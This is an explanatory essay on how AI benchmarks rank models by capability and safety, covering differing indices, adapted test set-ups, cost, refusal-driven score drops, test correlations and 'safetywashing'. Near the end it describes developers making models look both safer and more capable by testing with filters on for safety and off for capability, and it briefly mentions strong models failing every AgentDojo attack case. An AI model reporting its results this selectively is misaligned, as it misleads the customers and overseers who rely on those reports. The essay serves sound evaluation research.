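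In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places on three indices, with three different results. They were roughly tied on Epoch's index, and Fable led by 65 to 62 on the Intelligence Index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra led by 19.3 to 16.4 per cent on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks. The makers of GDPx chose fields where they expect advanced AI to have the most impact, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A town council choosing a model might reasonably care more about the omitted fields.

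### What a model can do and what it does in a test

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to discover. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3 per cent. A rival with a standard score between those two figures would count as more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra if we compared standard scores, but less capable if we used Astra's best score. OpenAI had announced 99.9 per cent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and anyone who compared that with the 70.3 per cent would wrongly think the newer model was much worse.

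Both scores can be correct, because they measure the model in different set-ups. If "capable" refers to what a model can do, there is a good case for using the higher score, since a lower one may only mean that the set-up limited the model. The higher score also suits the question of what a determined criminal could get out of a model. But a set-up adapted to one developer's models is a poor basis for comparing them with another developer's, unless the other developer's models also get a set-up adapted to them.

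Which model is more capable also depends on effort settings and cost. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, at $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, at $10.04 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at its highest setting, at $1.27 per task. Opus is more capable if cost doesn't matter, but Sol is much more capable for someone with about a dollar to spend on each task.

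Refusals raise a harder question, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Kan and colleagues note that safety filters lowered the GDPx scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They therefore published a second ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters sometimes activate, and gives partial credit for legal and financial tasks. They think either ranking can be defended as the correct one. The first is more useful to customers, who can't use an ability that the product blocks, while the second is closer to the ordinary meaning of "capable".

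### Why the choice of tests may matter less

Most of the problems described so far apply to "more capable" as well as "safer". The best argument for treating "more capable" as more objective is that models that score well on one capability test tend to score well on others, so different choices of tests and weights often give similar rankings.

A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Two testers each average five tests, with none in common. Suppose that scores are equally spread out on all ten tests, and that every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$ across models. The correlation between the two testers' averages is then

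$$\frac{5r}{1+4r}$$

If $r$ is 0.8, the two averages have a correlation of 0.95, even though the testers agreed on nothing. The correlation is 0.83 if $r$ is 0.5 and 0.36 if $r$ is 0.1. In the last case, a reader would need to know which tester to believe.

The November results fit this argument. Three publishers with different tests all put the same two models at the top, though they disagreed about which was first. Artificial Analysis ranks 74 models, and two unrelated rankings of that many models would have the same top two about once in 2,700 times.

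But correlations are usually strongest in a group that includes both very weak and very strong models, and buyers choose among the strong ones. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, six different models shared the top scores on its nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the overall leader but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Safety scores sometimes rise together too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found correlations of around 0.8 between several kinds of harm, but Li and colleagues' four tests of agents agreed no better than chance. The difference between capability and safety is therefore one of degree, and it depends on which safety tests are used.

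Capability tests also more often have results that a program can check, such as whether a piece of software runs. Going by the weights and scoring methods in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, about 40 per cent of the Intelligence Index comes from tests that programs check, and another 25 per cent from questions with a known answer. The remaining 35 per cent depends at least partly on judgements of quality, which resemble those a safety scorer makes. These include how well a model presents an analysis and whether the person in charge of a software project would accept its changes.

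Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Two benchmarks may therefore agree because both leave out the same difficult parts of a job.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, covering capability as well as safety. They found problems in how the benchmarks defined, tested and scored what they were meant to measure. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. A benchmark may also accidentally measure something extra. For example, if a logic puzzle requires an elaborate answer format, a model can solve the puzzle but fail because it formatted the answer incorrectly. Checkable answers make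 a score repeatable, but they don't guarantee that it measures reasoning.

Deciding which tasks matter is a value judgement too, even when tasks are weighted by how often they occur, as Artificial Analysis does in its separate indices for professions such as law and healthcare. A doctor may write notes every day and recognise a rare cancer once a year, but few patients would want note-writing to count hundreds of times as much as recognising the cancer.

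This is a weaker objection to "more capable" than to "safer". A law firm can set the weights according to its needs, and it bears most of the consequences if it chooses badly. Safety weights often trade harm to one person against harm to another, as when a model that is better with people in crisis is worse at refusing to help a poisoner. A customer can't settle that trade by considering only its own needs. Yu and colleagues' contrast between normative safety benchmarks and descriptive capability benchmarks is too sharp, but it reflects a real difference in whose interests are at stake.

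### When safety scores rise with capability

Developers often call a new model both safer and more capable. If safety tests partly measure capability, these may be one finding reported twice.

Ren, Basart and colleagues raised this worry in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of several dozen models a single capability score, based on what its results on standard tests had in common, and then checked how closely safety benchmarks correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. A developer could therefore train a larger model in the usual way and present the result as progress on safety. Scores on other safety benchmarks did not rise with capability, and a test of knowledge useful for making weapons rated more capable models as more dangerous.

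Those models are long out of date, but the 2026 results described earlier are just as mixed. In Desai and colleagues' study, one social-bias test tracked reasoning scores more closely than other bias tests did, which fits the worry. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both strong models, failed every AgentDojo case, and Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview riskier partly because it was more capable.

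A tester can estimate how much of a safety gain capability alone would predict. Suppose that among earlier models, each extra point of capability went with an extra half point on a safety test. If a new model gains 8 points of capability and 5 on the safety test, capability predicts 4 of those 5 points. The remaining point might come from better safety training, though with few models it could easily be chance.

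The 4 predicted points still have value. A skilled surgeon's patients are safer because of the surgeon's skill, and a model that knows more medicine may give less dangerous advice for the same reason. Patients don't need to separate safety from skill, but someone judging whether a company's safety research is working does, because the company might have gained those 4 points without doing any safety research.

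Other safety measures lower capability scores, as the filters did on GDPx. A developer can then make a model look good on both counts by running the safety tests with the filters on and the capability tests with them off. Each score would be accurate, but no customer could buy a product that achieves both. The claim that a model is "safer and more capable" is supported only if both results come from the same configuration.
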